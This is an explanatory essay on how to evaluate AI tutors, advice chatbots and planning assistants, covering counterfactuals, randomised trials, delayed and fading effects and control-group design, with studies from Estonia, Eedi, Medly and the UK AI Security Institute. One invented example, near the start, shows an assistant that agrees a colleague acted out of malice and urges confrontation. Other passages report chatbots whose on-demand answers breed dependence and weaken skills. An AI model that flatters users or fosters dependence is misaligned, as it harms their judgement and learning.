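# Delayed effects, counterfactuals and credit assignment in evaluating human-facing AI

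## What an evaluation of a tutor, an assistant or a strategist has to establish

A human-facing AI system is one whose value lies in what happens to the people it teaches, helps or advises, rather than in its output alone. Examples include a chatbot that tutors teenagers in mathematics, an assistant that people consult about a quarrel at work, and a model that drafts plans for a military staff. Evaluating such a system means finding out whether people end up better off for having used it, and by how much. The outcome that matters is long-term, such as a skill that a pupil still has years later or the political result of a military campaign. It comes late, other people and events help to produce it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system.

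A coding task, by comparison, can be scored within minutes. HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, comes with tests for each problem, and a computer runs them on the function a model writes. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, count HumanEval among the benchmarks on which evaluators check output against a known right answer. They object that for tutors, coaches and advisers such a check leaves out the interaction's effect on the user, for which there is no answer key.

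### A pupil, a quarrel and a blocked strait

In February 2025 Estonia's president announced AI Leap, a national programme for AI in schools. In its first school year, students in grades 10 and 11 got a learning app meant to make them think rather than hand them answers. Ivo Visak, who heads the programme, reports about 12,500 accounts in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*, with 4,000 to 5,700 students using the app each month in spring. OpenAI puts the number of Estonian students on ChatGPT Edu, its chatbot for education, at over 20,000. These figures measure reach, but Margit Sutrop argues in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that the programme succeeds if it strengthens learning. An evaluation therefore has to measure what these students can do on their own in their final examinations, and later at university or in a job. The earliest useful results come a year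 or two after first use, and full results take perhaps a decade. The study described in OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) is shorter, following nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 "over several months".

Many things besides the app will affect those students. The independent risk analysis that AI Leap publishes treats the app as one part of a system that also includes teaching practices, school culture and human relationships. Jaan Aru, who leads the research on the programme's impact, points to social media as another demand on the students' time. He cited statistics that about 40 per cent of students spend at least four hours a day on it, according to *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, a report in the regional newspaper Kuulutaja.

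Economides and colleagues give an invented example for the assistant. A user describes a conflict and assumes the other person acted out of malice. One system agrees and recommends a confrontation. Another acknowledges the feeling, keeps several interpretations open and leaves the decision to the user. The long-term outcomes are whether the relationship survives and whether, after a year of such advice, the user has become a better or worse judge of other people. The quarrel may be over in weeks, but a change in judgement could take many months to show. In the meantime, friends and family will have given their own advice, and the other person will also influence how the quarrel ends. That person is affected by the system's advice without using the system, so an evaluation that surveys only users will miss the effects on them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions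 for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders and ask designers to consider both immediate and longer-term harm to them.

Suppose a hostile neighbour has closed a strait to shipping, and a headquarters asks an AI strategist for courses of action, which are alternative plans that set out who does what, when and with which forces. The commander picks one and alters it. Ships may be sailing again within a month, but the long-term outcome is whether the strait stays open on terms the government can accept, which takes years to find out. The result depends on the commander's changes, the units that carry out the plan, the allies and the weather. Unlike a mathematics tutor, the strategist also faces an adversary who is trying to make the plan fail.

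### The score that nobody sees

Statisticians define the effect of a system with a pair of potential outcomes. Write Y(1) for the outcome with the system and Y(0) for the outcome of the same person, over the same period, without it. The treatment effect is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

If a pupil would score 62 in the final test with the tutor and 58 without it, the tutor's effect on this pupil is 4 points. The school can record only one of these scores, because the pupil either gets the tutor or does not. The outcome that did not happen is called the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the impossibility of observing both outcomes the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". One of his examples, which is very close to the case of an AI tutor, is a fourth grader who spends a year in a new arithmetic programme and therefore does not spend that year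 in the standard one. More detailed records do not solve the problem, because even a log of the pupil's every keystroke would not include the score the pupil would have got otherwise.

Holland discusses a light switch. If you flick it and the light comes on, you believe you know both outcomes for the same room, with the switch on and with it off. This assumes that the room would respond now as it did a moment ago, and that the earlier trial left no trace. A programming problem meets both assumptions well enough that an evaluator can give the same problem to one model and then to another. But a tutor is supposed to change the pupil lastingly, so an evaluator can't try the same pupil both ways. A pupil who has learned fractions can't go back to September and spend the year differently.

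An evaluation also has to describe Y(0). Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some other cause, and "without the AI tutor" can mean very different things. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five UK schools. Students who had help from the LearnLM model solved 66.2 per cent of novel problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for students who had human tutors alone. In OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT's "study mode" with over 300 college students, the comparison group had Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews switched off. Students with access to study mode scored roughly 15 per cent higher in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was too small to tell from chance. Both trials are developers' tests of their own products, and both yield an "effect of AI tutoring",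 but the first applies to schools that already offer human tutors and the second to students who would otherwise study alone with a search engine.

### What a lottery can do

For people, Holland's solution is to estimate an average effect across many pupils instead of the effect on a single pupil. In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide who gets the system. Those who don't get it form the control group, and their results stand in for the missing Y(0). Because the draw does not depend on talent or motivation, two large groups will differ at the start only by chance, and the difference between their average scores at the end estimates the average treatment effect.

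It is worth seeing what goes wrong without the lottery. Suppose that the tutor adds 4 points to every pupil's score and that keen pupils sign up for it. They would have scored 58 anyway; the others score 50. A plain comparison of users (62) with non-users (50) shows a gain of 12 points. Holland's algebra divides that gap into the real effect and the head start:

12 = 4 + (58 − 50)

Keenness is a confounder here because it influences both who uses the system and how they fare. A confounder can also hide a benefit. Suppose struggling pupils sign up instead, and the tutor raises their average score from 46 to 50. If non-users also average 50, a good tutor appears to have no effect.

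Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) used a lottery in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and technology. The researchers drew lots among classes of similar subject and level. In some classes, instructors immediately introduced AI tools they had designed, while in the control classes they waited one teaching term. The researchers then compared how far each class's scores on supervised exams, taken without AI, had moved from earlier years. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations.

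A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a group's scores are. Researchers use it as a unit because a point is not worth the same in every university's examinations. Where the SD is 10 points, 0.32 SD is about 3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63 per cent of it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59 SD. This is partly because the lottery selected classes rather than individual students, and after exclusions the learning result is based on 44 class-terms during the experiment, with 67 earlier ones for comparison.

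Trials of this kind used to be scarce. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) searched over 800 papers on AI in schools and found 20 with strong causal evidence. By November, Stanford SCALE's update of that review (2026) counted 52.

The average effect is the right quantity for a ministry that must decide about thousands of pupils. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the particular unit someone cares about. The commander cares about one strait, and there is no population of similar straits to randomize over, so staffs turn to wargames, which can be repeated but don't include the real adversary.

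### Four obstacles that are easy to confuse

When people call a human-facing system "hard to evaluate", they may mean that there is nothing to compare the result with, that the result has many causes, that the system acted in many steps, or that the result comes late. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Assigning the tutor by lottery creates a control group, which shows what the pupils who used the tutor would have scored without it on the day of the test. It doesn't show how long the gain lasts, how much of it the teachers produced or which of the tutor's replies caused it.

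Randomisation evens out other influences between the groups but does not remove them, so many causes can still contribute to the result of a good trial. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the instructors invented the tools and adjusted them during the term, so the 0.32 SD gain is the combined effect of the software and a teacher who had built it for that class. Li and colleagues think this is why it worked. The same software might do less, or nothing, with an instructor who had no part in making it. Working out how much each cause contributed to a result is called credit assignment. Dividing the gain between tutor and teacher would itself depend on some comparison, and would not show whether the gain lasts or which replies produced the tutor's share.

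Credit must also be assigned among the steps in a sequence. A tutor may exchange thousands of messages with a pupil in a year, and a hint on Tuesday changes what the pupil asks on Wednesday, but there is only one score at the end for all of it. The measurement suite that OpenAI is testing in Estonia includes automatic graders that score single "learning moments" on whether the learner reached the objective and whether the exchange followed sound teaching principles. These scores describe how an exchange went but don't measure what it added to the student's knowledge a year later. OpenAI also plans to track students over time and give them standardised tests. Even a perfect ranking of the tutor's replies would not show whether the pupil would have done as well with a textbook, what the teacher added or whether any of the gains will last.

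The horizon of an evaluation is the delay between use of the system and measurement of its effect. Many horizons are very short. Fesler and colleagues mention one-time experiments of 20 minutes. Li and colleagues waited until the end of term, and *One Click Away*, a randomised trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, ran for two years. When evaluators can't wait for the long-term outcome, they use a proxy, which is any short-term measure used in its place. A proxy with a statistical justification is called a surrogate, and that justification requires its own data. Even a supervised examination is a proxy if the aim is lasting knowledge.

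An evaluation's conclusion can depend on which proxy it uses. Li and colleagues also measured engagement and satisfaction and found no detectable change in either, though the estimates were slightly negative. A university that had looked only at its course evaluations would have concluded that the tools did nothing. Estonian students gave the AI Leap app an average of 3.07 out of 5, and Visak reports that their most frequent complaint was that it asked too many questions instead of answering. The app is supposed to ask questions, so the rating may be weak evidence either that students learned or that they didn't.

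Waiting longer removes the need for a proxy but not the other obstacles. Even ten years on, we can't observe the score a pupil would have had without the AI, and more causes and steps will have contributed to the score we do observe. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports a case from secondary schools in central China. Scores in regular examinations fell within six months of a student's first use of AI, but the full drop in entrance examination scores took about two years to appear. The researchers could see this delay because they had 30 months of data. However, the students chose when to start using AI rather than being randomly assigned, and a student who is already slipping may turn to AI for that reason.

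Waiting also creates a problem specific to software, because the developer keeps changing the product. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), an evaluation of Medly's science tutor that Medly paid for, proposes a series of small randomised trials run by teachers and repeated as the tutor changes. The early results favour the tutor, but the follow-up was short and some students dropped out.

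## How effects fade, grow or reverse over time

A treatment effect compares two outcomes on a particular day, and both go on changing afterwards. Pupils who had the tutor keep learning, and so do pupils who didn't. It makes more sense to treat the effect as a curve. If Y₁(t) and Y₀(t) are the pupils' average outcomes with and without the tutor, t years after the course ends, the effect at that time is:

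τ(t) = Y₁(t) − Y₀(t)

An evaluator who tests the pupils once gets a single point on this curve. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD by the end of the course, and the gain then halves every year:

τ(t) = 0.30 × (1/2)^t

Suppose also that the trial is large enough to measure the effect to within 0.10 SD either way, and that the evaluators assess the same tutor with the same pupils each time. At the end of the course, they find a range of 0.20 to 0.40 SD and report a success. A year later, the range is 0.05 to 0.25 SD, which is still a favorable result. After two years, it is −0.025 to 0.175 SD, and they report no significant effect because the range includes zero.

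The date can also decide which of two products looks better. Compare this tutor with an invented rival that starts with a gain of 0.05 SD and adds 0.05 each year:

| Effect in SD | End of course | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain halves each year | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| Gain builds each year | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A school that chooses a tutor by its end-of-course results will buy the one that is worse from the second year on. That may still be the right choice if the pupils sit a university entrance examination at the end of the course, because they keep their university places even if the extra knowledge fades.

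### Why gains fade

Fade-out, the shrinking of an effect after the intervention ends, can happen without any forgetting. Suppose a test has a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, and pupils with the tutor finish the course averaging 60 while the control group averages 57. A year later the averages are 68 and 66.5. Both groups have improved, but the gap has halved from 0.30 to 0.15 SD because the control group learned faster. Measuring the effect in SDs can also produce fade-out when the gap in points stays the same. If scores spread out as pupils get older and the SD grows from 10 points to 15, a constant lead of 3 points drops from 0.30 to 0.20 SD.

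Control groups catch up largely because schools keep teaching them. In *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions*, Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017) argue that an effect is most likely to last when it concerns a skill that teaching can change, that matters for later success, and that the children would not have learned anyway. Early arithmetic meets the first two conditions but often fails the third. A class whose tutor gets it through fractions by March is ahead only until the other classes finish fractions in June. Bailey and colleagues add that an effect can also survive if later schooling is good enough to sustain it, or if the gain comes just in time to help someone secure an opportunity, as with the entrance examination above.

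Another explanation for fade-out is that a programme can raise a child's test score without building the other skills that usually accompany that score. *Fadeout in an Early Mathematics Intervention* (Bailey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed a successful preschool mathematics programme, matching children from the programme with control children who had the same score when it ended. If unchallenging lessons in later grades caused the fade-out, they should have held back both groups equally. But the matched control children pulled ahead, and the researchers attributed about 72 per cent of the fade-out to differences that existed before the programme began. Children who reach a given score without help tend to have stronger earlier skills, which continue to help them learn. The same score can therefore predict lower later achievement when a child reached it with a tutor's help, which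 makes it harder to forecast late results from early ones.

Some gains last at least a year. Researchers randomly assigned 7th grade classrooms to use ASSISTments, an online tool for mathematics homework, or to carry on as usual. WestEd's *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning* reports an effect of 0.1 SD at the end of 8th grade, a year after the intervention finished. That is small, but it's about what would remain if a 0.20 SD gain had halved.

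### Gains that take a year to appear

An effect can also grow. A pupil who is secure in fractions learns more from algebra lessons, and then more from later lessons that use algebra. A weekly quiz takes time to become a habit, and teachers need time to learn how to use its results.

The company Eedi makes a mathematics platform for schools in which each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question points to a known misconception. Its two-year trial started in 2023 with pupils aged 11 to 12 in 20 UK schools. Half the participants were randomly assigned to use the platform for lessons and homework, and the rest continued as usual, which mostly meant using another mathematics platform. The trial did not include Eedi's AI tutor, but it shows how a short evaluation can miss a delayed effect. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* reports no clear difference at six months, then an effect of 0.17 SD at 12 months,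 0.46 at 18 and 0.30 at 24.

The pupils used the platform throughout, so this curve shows growth during use but not what happens after a school stops. The later points are much less reliable than the earlier ones. Eedi reports that the trial began with about 3,450 pupils and finished with 1,192, in nine schools. Of the schools originally assigned to each group, 81 per cent of control schools and 62.5 per cent of Eedi schools dropped out, which fits 16 schools per group at the start and three control and six Eedi schools at the end. With so few control schools, one unusually strong or weak mathematics department could change the result considerably. An analysis by Kirk Vanacore, which Eedi cites, found that the two groups remained comparable, but that the pupils who stayed were somewhat lower-attaining than those who started. In the first year, pupils who began below the median had gained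 more than average (0.23 SD), so some of the apparent growth may come from a change in which pupils were left to test.

Eedi has described the first-year result in several ways. Groot, in *How Eedi drives meaningful maths gains*, gives an effect of 0.15 SD, with p below 0.001, and equates it to three to four months of extra progress. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the platform had no effect.) The press release from Eedi (2025) gives two months for all pupils, and Eedi elsewhere reports the underlying effect as a statistically significant 0.17 SD. The larger effect was therefore reported as fewer months of progress. Groot compares the gain with a typical year's growth among American pupils, while Eedi's account of the full two years uses a British conversion table. That account also gives 0.17 SD, but with p = 0.053 and a confidence interval from just below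 zero to 0.34, and describes the result as "on the cusp of significance".

Two nearly identical effects can have such different p-values if their margins of error differ. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) describes the trial as randomised by school. Pupils in the same school resemble each other, so 2,900 pupils in 20 schools provide less information than 2,900 pupils chosen individually. Treating them as independent would give a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of about 0.04 SD, while the interval in the later account implies about 0.09. The earlier analysis may have treated pupils as independent and the later one may have allowed for the grouping by school, although Eedi gives no reason for the change in its accounts. The wider interval is safer to use, and it makes the first-year result promising but just about explainable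 by chance.

WhatWorked Education, a British organisation, evaluated the trial and did all the analyses. Eedi writes that it commissioned the trial, so presumably it also paid for it. To its credit, the company has published a separate one-year trial that found an effect of only 0.10 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.24. Eedi blames reluctant schools, where 66 per cent of teachers set the platform only as homework. That may be right, but there is little difference to explain, because the two trials' intervals at 12 months overlap over most of their length.

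Eedi's figures for keen users need more caution. After the first year it reported 0.34 SD for pupils who had answered at least 120 questions, double the average effect, and concluded that schools could double the impact by getting more pupils to do so. About 49 per cent of pupils had reached that number. The method takes the average gain across everyone and credits all of it to these pupils:

0.17 / 0.49 ≈ 0.35

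This is correct only if pupils who answered fewer than 120 questions gained nothing. The same evaluators were more careful in their paper on the science tutor Medly, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, where they declined to interpret such thresholds as causal effects.

### Effects that vanish and come back

Project STAR, a class-size experiment in Tennessee, is the usual example of an effect that disappears from test scores and reappears in adulthood. Between 1985 and 1989, it randomly assigned 11,571 children in 79 schools to small classes of about 15 or regular classes of about 22, from kindergarten to third grade. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) linked the children to tax records from their twenties.

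Chetty and colleagues found that small classes raised test scores early on, and that at age 20 the children who had been in them were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college. At 27 there was no clear difference in earnings, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain or loss of a few per cent. People often misreport this result as "small classes raise earnings".

The earnings result comes from comparing classrooms. The lottery had also assigned each child's teacher and classmates, so Chetty and colleagues could use the classmates' scores at the end of the first year to measure how good the classroom was. Those scores reflect the teacher, the other children and anything else that went on in the room. Children in a classroom one SD better scored higher at once. Their advantage in tests had mostly gone by the later grades, but at 27 they earned about 3 per cent more.

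The most likely explanation is that good classrooms also taught things that the tests didn't cover. In fourth and eighth grade, teachers still rated these children higher on effort and initiative and lower on disruptive behaviour. If so, the effect that seemed to return was a different one that had lasted all along but that nobody measured for years. In *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters used admission lotteries and found a similar pattern. Preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores, but it reduced several disciplinary problems and raised college attendance.

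An AI tutor's effects could also fade on tests and reappear later. Pupils who get used to checking their own work might keep the habit after their advantage in algebra fades. That possibility is a reason to measure habits, but it doesn't excuse every tutor whose test gains disappear. Most faded effects haven't been checked against long-term data such as tax records, so we don't know how many would show a late benefit.

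### When help turns into harm

Tennessee also ran a programme whose effect went from positive to negative. Its state pre-kindergarten for four-year-olds from low-income families had more applicants than places, and many sites admitted children by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 of these children through state records in *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade* (2022). Among the children the study tested individually, those who had attended were ahead when pre-kindergarten ended, but the control group caught up during kindergarten. From third to sixth grade, children who had won a place scored lower on state tests than those who had not, and the gap was largest in sixth grade. They also had more disciplinary infractions and worse attendance.

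Because places were assigned by lottery, differences between families are unlikely to explain these results. The lottery doesn't identify the mechanism, though, and some of the control children attended other childcare. Ordinary catching up by the control children could explain why the gap closed, but not why the children who attended pre-kindergarten then fell behind. Something about the programme, or about how later schools treated its pupils, must have done lasting harm compared with what the other children got. An evaluation that stopped at the end of pre-kindergarten would have found a benefit and missed the later harm.

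The measured effect of Youth Aware of Mental Health, a programme for schools, changed within a year. The programme uses role play led by an outside professional. Schools Week's *Some mental health schemes actually increased emotional difficulties, finds landmark trial* reports that the evaluators found no significant overall effect shortly after the lessons, but some sign of a reduction in emotional difficulties in schools that had managed to deliver them. Nine to twelve months later, emotional difficulties had increased. The evaluators hadn't expected this and advised against using the programme.

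Dependence is a well-understood way for help from AI to turn into harm. A chatbot that gives students the answers raises their homework marks but removes practice that would have raised their later exam marks. Eedi recounts an experiment with about a thousand mathematics students in a Turkish high school, in which those who had practised with GPT-4 did worse in a closed-book exam than those who had practised without it. In a related experiment with chess, learners who could ask for hints at any time did worse than learners who got tips at fixed intervals. The learners who could ask for hints kept doing so even though they knew it was bad for them, which suggests that dependence can grow even among people who want to learn.

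When people come to depend on an AI system, their performance with it may stay high for years while their performance without it falls. An evaluator has to decide which of the two matters. For a school that examines pupils without AI, what matters is clearly how they perform without it. The slow fall in entrance examination scores at the Chinese secondary schools mentioned earlier may be an example of this decline.

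The same worry about judgement applies to personal assistants, and a follow-up after two or three weeks, as in a UK trial of AI advice, is too short to settle it. An AI strategist's advantage, by contrast, can fade because the adversary studies its plans and adapts, so good results in the first month in the strait are weak evidence of how it will perform in the second year.

### Models change faster than pupils

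Project STAR's earnings results appeared about 25 years after the experiment began. They were still useful because a class of 15 children in 2011 was much like one in 1985, whereas AI products don't stay that similar over time.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index ranks models by combining many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, some fifteen models would take the lead during a trial as long as Eedi's. A school may be happy with an older model for years, but developers do swap models inside a product, as happened to Khanmigo partway through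 its Tennessee trial. When that happens, the pupils in one treatment group haven't all had the same treatment.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* distinguishes evaluation lag, the wait between a product's release and credible evidence about it, from intervention drift, the changes to the product during that wait. The paper recommends short trials, such as the four-week Medly trial. Pupils with the tutor scored 0.33 SD higher than pupils who revised as they liked. Of 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 missed the last one, with a higher dropout rate in the control group (33.2 per cent) than in the tutor group (27.7 per cent).

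Medly's effect of 0.33 SD after four weeks is not directly comparable to Eedi's 0.30 SD after two years, because Medly's pupils took a test written for the topic they had just revised, while Eedi's took a standardised mathematics test. A long series of four-week trials would show whether each new version still helps after four weeks, but not how its effect changes after that, unless the evaluators tested the same pupils again later.

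A late result about an old version can still be useful. The Medly evaluators distinguish the technology, which changes quickly, from instructional features such as diagnostic feedback, which change slowly, and from the teaching aim behind them, which may hardly change at all. A result about a feature can still apply after the model that delivered it has been replaced. The second trial that Eedi set up with Google DeepMind is well designed for this. It compares a tutor that has a strong teaching prompt with one that has the same prompt plus the student's record of quizzes and misconceptions. How much that record helps will still matter when the model is replaced, but the answer could change, since a stronger model might infer from three replies what the older one could infer only from a year of records.

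A result about "AI tutors" in general carries over much less well. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes two studies of AI tutors by the same researcher. In the first, a little AI-powered practice may have helped struggling middle schoolers in mathematics. In the second, an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades. If two current products can differ this much, a product from three years ago is poor evidence about a new one unless both help pupils in the same way. When they do, late evidence of harm is especially valuable. If a study found that getting answers on demand eroded pupils' skills over two years, that should worry anyone selling a product that works this way, whichever model it uses.

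### Waiting and deciding

England's government has decided not to wait for long-term results. In *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, the Department for Education promises schools the tools by the end of 2027, with trials beginning in 2026. *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) quotes Becky Francis, head of the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, as saying that the evidence on AI tutoring "is in its infancy". A trial that started in autumn 2026, ran for a school year and then followed the pupils for two more could not report before late 2029. Waiting until then would keep the tools from up to 450,000 children a year, by the department's count, for two years. Those children would miss out on help if the tools work, but would be spared damage if the tools act like answers on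 demand.

Long-term evidence may also arrive late or not at all. An earlier trial of Eedi was meant to use results from the GCSEs, the national examinations at 16. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes three new evaluation reports* explains that the government cancelled the 2020 examinations during the pandemic, so the evaluators could no longer estimate the effect on attainment as planned. Another trial, of a mathematics programme for students retaking the GCSE, ran from October 2018 to April 2025. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-for-Life evaluation report* attributes the delay in reporting to legal issues over data security. Eedi's two-year trial also lost schools before it finished.

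The case for waiting is strongest when a decision is hard to undo. A ministry that dismisses its human tutors to pay for an AI tutor can't easily get them back, so it should want to see results from the second and third years first. If it instead adds the AI tutor to what schools already offer, it can withdraw it after a bad result. Going ahead on early evidence is then reasonable, as long as somebody keeps testing the pupils without the AI's help after the first good result. That follow-up costs little compared with the programme, but it has to start before the rollout, while there are still pupils without the tutor to compare with.

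## Finding a comparison for what did not happen

Any follow-up has to compare users with people who don't have the system, and somebody has to decide what those people do instead. They might do nothing, talk to a person or use a different chatbot.

### Personal advice against a chat about hobbies

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 adults for a trial of personal advice from a chatbot (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant completed questionnaires on mood and well-being, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and answered questions about their own situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

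In eight of the conditions, the model discussed the person's problem. These eight covered every combination of three features that could be on or off: instructions that stressed safety, instructions to give concrete steps, and access to the person's questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when they also said whether they had followed any advice.

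Of the people who got personal advice, 75.6 per cent said they had followed it, and the figure was above 60 per cent even for high-stakes advice. People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who didn't, and their well-being improved more. An evaluator who had run only those eight conditions would naturally conclude that the assistant gets people to act and that acting on its advice makes their lives better.

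The hobby group's results remove most of the support for that conclusion. In this group, 59.5 per cent also reported following advice, since GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even when talking about hobbies. People who followed a hobby tip gave it the same extra point. Their well-being had also improved more than that of people who ignored the tips, and the gap was at least as large as in the advice conditions. Straight after the conversation, people who got personal advice scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a well-being measure that combined ten questionnaires. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.04).

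The two groups were following different advice, so the 16-point difference between 75.6 and 59.5 per cent doesn't measure how many more people acted because of personal advice. One person might have applied for a job and another might have tried a new recipe. Some of those who applied for a job would have done it anyway, and the hobby group's answers about recipes can't show how many. To find out, the researchers would have to ask both groups about the same actions, such as whether they had applied for a job or seen a doctor since the first session.

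When GPT-4o could see the person's answers, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and well-being at follow-up was slightly higher than without that access. But even personalised advice did no better than talking about hobbies. A developer who compared only the versions with and without access would have correctly found that personalisation improves well-being, but would have missed this result.

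### What the control group does instead

The trial supports the claim that 20 minutes of personal advice from GPT-4o does no more for well-being after a few weeks than 20 minutes of chat about a hobby. That is narrower than the claim in the paper's full title that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", because the trial had no group that didn't chat at all. Any friendly conversation with GPT-4o might have left people a little better or worse off than no conversation, and both groups would have shared that effect.

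Luettgau and colleagues report that well-being had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up. That doesn't show whether the chatbot affected it, because people's well-being can drift over three weeks without any chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, loneliness fell over the semester among the students who got the AI programme, but it also fell in the control group, as one would expect while students make friends. A before-and-after comparison would have counted the whole fall as the programme's effect, when only the part beyond the control group's fall was. On one measure of positive mood, the programme protected students from a decline seen in the control group, a benefit that a before-and-after comparison would have missed.

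Adding a group that doesn't chat would change the question to whether talking to the chatbot is worth doing at all. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on simulated therapy sessions, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them access and put the rest on a waiting list. Any difference between the groups includes the effects of daily reminders, attention and the hope of getting better, as well as the effect of the therapy techniques.

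A health service that has nothing else to offer these patients needs to know the combined effect, but a developer who wants to know whether the therapeutic training was worth its cost needs a control group that talks to an ordinary chatbot just as often. A waiting-list control group can also make a product look better than it is, because people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for other help.

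Developers often want to compare two versions of the same system. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial comparing AI made to seek a relationship with the user and AI made to avoid one. The relationship-seeking version made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment. After a month, its effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This gives a precise answer to a designer deciding how warm a companion should be, but a lonely person deciding whether to have an AI companion at all needs a comparison with people who have none.

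### Access can be assigned, but people choose how to use it

Researchers can randomly assign who gets a chatbot, but users decide how long they talk to it and whether they take its advice. Random assignment guards against existing differences between people only when researchers compare the groups as originally assigned. In the UK trial, researchers did not assign anyone to follow the advice. As Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, someone ready to make changes in life may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, even if the advice contributes nothing.

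A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows how much these two kinds of comparison can differ. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end they measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

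The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. However, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and had higher dependence and problematic use. This doesn't show that chatbots make heavy users lonely, because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned. Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't help with a person whose relationship ends in the second week, who then feels lonelier and talks to ChatGPT for longer. Heavy use may still be harmful, but the trial can't separate its effect from that of a bad month.

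The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. Holding time constant can undo the randomisation, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16, so comparing people who spent six minutes a day matches unusually keen text users with about average engaging-voice users. If keen people tend to be lonelier, the voice will look better even if it has no effect. Researchers can safely adjust for things they measured before random assignment, such as starting loneliness, but adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference that isn't there.

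To learn whether long conversations cause loneliness, researchers would have to change their length by lottery. They could send extra reminders to a random half of the users. Suppose the reminders raise average use from 5 to 9 minutes a day, and the reminded group ends up 0.08 points lonelier on a four-point scale. That suggests an effect of 0.02 points for each extra minute:

0.08 / (9 − 5) = 0.02

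This calculation assumes that the reminders affect loneliness only by getting people to chat longer. It also applies only to people who respond to reminders, who may differ from those who already talk to a chatbot for hours.

The same reasoning connects the effect of having a product with the effect of using it. If a school gives pupils a tutor, half of them open it, and average scores rise by 2 points, then the pupils who used it gained 4 points on average. This holds only if the tutor did nothing for pupils who never opened it and the control group had no access to it. (Eedi's doubtful figure for its keenest pupils came from the same kind of division.) A ministry that pays for every licence, used or not, should base its decision on the 2 points, while the 4-point gain matters more to a pupil deciding whether to open the tutor.

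### Imitating a trial with survey data

Often no lottery has decided who gets to use AI, and people have already been using it for years. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people in which daily users of generative AI had 30 per cent greater odds of at least moderate depression. Surveying people only once leaves it unclear whether AI use contributes to depression or depressed people turn to AI.

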